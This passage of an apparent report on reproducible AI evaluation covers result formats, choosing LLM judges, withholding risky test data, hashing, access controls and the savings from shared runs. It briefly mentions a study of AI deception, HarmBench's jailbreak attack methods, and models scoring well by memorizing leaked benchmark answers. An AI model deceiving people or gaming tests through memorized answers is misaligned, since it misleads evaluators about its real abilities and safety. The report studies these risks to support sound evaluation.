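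The format still had gaps in version 0.2.2. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one reviewer noted that the identifier used only the model's name, and asked whether two runs of the same model with different settings should share one. Another replied that every run would get its own. The coalition needs to settle this, because two judges that differ only in reasoning effort can have quite different costs and error rates.

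A shared format can show how tests differ, even though it can't make them comparable. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page offers responses from 81 models to 400 harmful requests, taken from another Stanford project's safety leaderboard. That leaderboard sends each request directly and grades the reply with its own classifier, whereas the original HarmBench disguises requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier. Without this information, a reader comparing two "HarmBench scores" could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in safety.

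### Which judges can others still use?

A hosted judge needs only an account and a few lines of code, but the tester doesn't control how long it stays available. Choosing a dated version, as the deception study did with GPT-5.1, prevents silent updates, but the provider can still retire that version.

An open-weight judge can remain available as long as someone keeps a copy, but running it takes suitable hardware. Gemma 4 31B, JudgeArena's cheapest judge, needs about 62 gigabytes to store its 31 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which is too much for the 48-gigabyte graphics processor that Lushtaku and colleagues used for smaller models. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the size but slightly changes the model, so the run record should include the number format.

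Lushtaku and colleagues recommend open-weight judges partly because hosted ones can change or disappear, yet they ran the open-weight model Gemma through OpenRouter, which passes requests to outside hosts. The host may affect individual verdicts, but this is a sensible compromise because others can still run a saved copy of the model if the host drops it.

The best judge for a task may not be open-weight. In the deception study, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met the researchers' standard for agreement with people on both sets of 30 conversations. DeepSeek's model had a kappa of 0.60 on one set and 0.97 on the other, so the sets were probably too small to rule it out.

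A publisher that needs a closed judge can prepare for the judge's retirement by having an open-weight judge grade the same essays while both are available. At $0.0016 a call, 100 extra grades cost 16 cents. Once the closed judge is retired, testers can run the open-weight one, check that it still gives the stored grades, and compare those grades with the closed judge's.

### What to hold back

Some test material is dangerous to publish. A label-flip test for a safety benchmark may rewrite a harmless response to help with a crime, so publishing the test also publishes the harmful response. The deception researchers acknowledge a similar risk, because people could use their conversations to train models to deceive. The researchers used invented companies and simulated customers, which at least avoids exposing real people.

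Published questions and answers can also end up in the training data of future models, which may then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that this could affect every benchmark in JudgeArena except compar:IA, a growing French collection of chatbot comparisons. Tests drawn from its newest conversations would be less likely to have this problem.

Privacy and licenses also limit what a tool can release. Student essays and chatbot conversations can contain personal details even with the names removed. JudgeArena's data comes under several licenses. In one set of public chatbot comparisons, the users' prompts are free to reuse with credit, but the models' answers fall under each AI company's terms. One set of comparison responses is licensed only for noncommercial use.

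A tester who has to withhold some material can still nearly always publish the verdicts with item numbers, which lets readers recompute the statistics. Publishing a random sample of the items would also let readers judge whether the grades seem fair, while the rest stay out of training data.

A published hash lets the tester prove later that a private file hasn't changed, but it doesn't reliably hide short or predictable text. An outsider could learn a hidden verdict by hashing "pass" and "fail" and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this.

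Controlled access allows more thorough checks. Approved researchers can sign an agreement and read the full records in private storage. Inspect supports such storage through several cloud services. Or the data's owner can run an outsider's judge on the private responses and return only the verdicts. Both methods depend on the owner, who could refuse a critic or respond slowly, so it would be better for a third party to decide who gets access.

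Official guidance also asks for reproducibility. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft, AI 800-2, with voluntary advice on how to run automated benchmark evaluations and report the results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further, committing the companies that sign it to make their evaluations of the riskiest models reproducible. But these companies send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so the commitment may not help an independent researcher who wants to repeat a test.

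### Does sharing save more than shrinking benchmarks?

Hugging Face says an AI company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist might each pay to run nearly the same evaluation. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than "every compression technique combined" (compression means testing on fewer items), but its figures support this for only one type of benchmark.

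| Type of benchmark | Possible reduction in size | Saving from the reduction | Saving if two teams share each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 100 to 200 times | 99% or more | 50% |
| Agents | 2 to 3.5 times | 50–71% | 50% |
| Agents that train models | No general method | About 0% | 50% |

Sharing runs saves more than shrinking the benchmark when the agent has to train its own models. For other agent benchmarks, sharing each run between two teams saves only as much as the low end of what shrinking can save.

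Sharing outputs saves more money when more teams use them. If the four teams in Hugging Face's example each paid for the same PaperBench run, they would spend $38,000. If one paid $9,500 and the other three regraded its outputs for $1,320 each, the total would be about $13,500, a saving of 65%. If the others only recomputed the statistics, the saving would be 75%. However, four separate runs would also let the teams measure how much the agent's performance varies between attempts, which they cannot do by regrading one run's outputs.

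Sharing also can't help the first team that tests a new model, because there is nothing to reuse. It works best for older models that many people use as a comparison, and for judge tests, where testers can reuse one set of human-graded responses for every new judge.

Ndzomga's method for shrinking agent benchmarks depends on complete results from earlier agents. If earlier testers have published their results for each task, a new team can use them to choose a smaller set of tasks without paying to run those agents itself.
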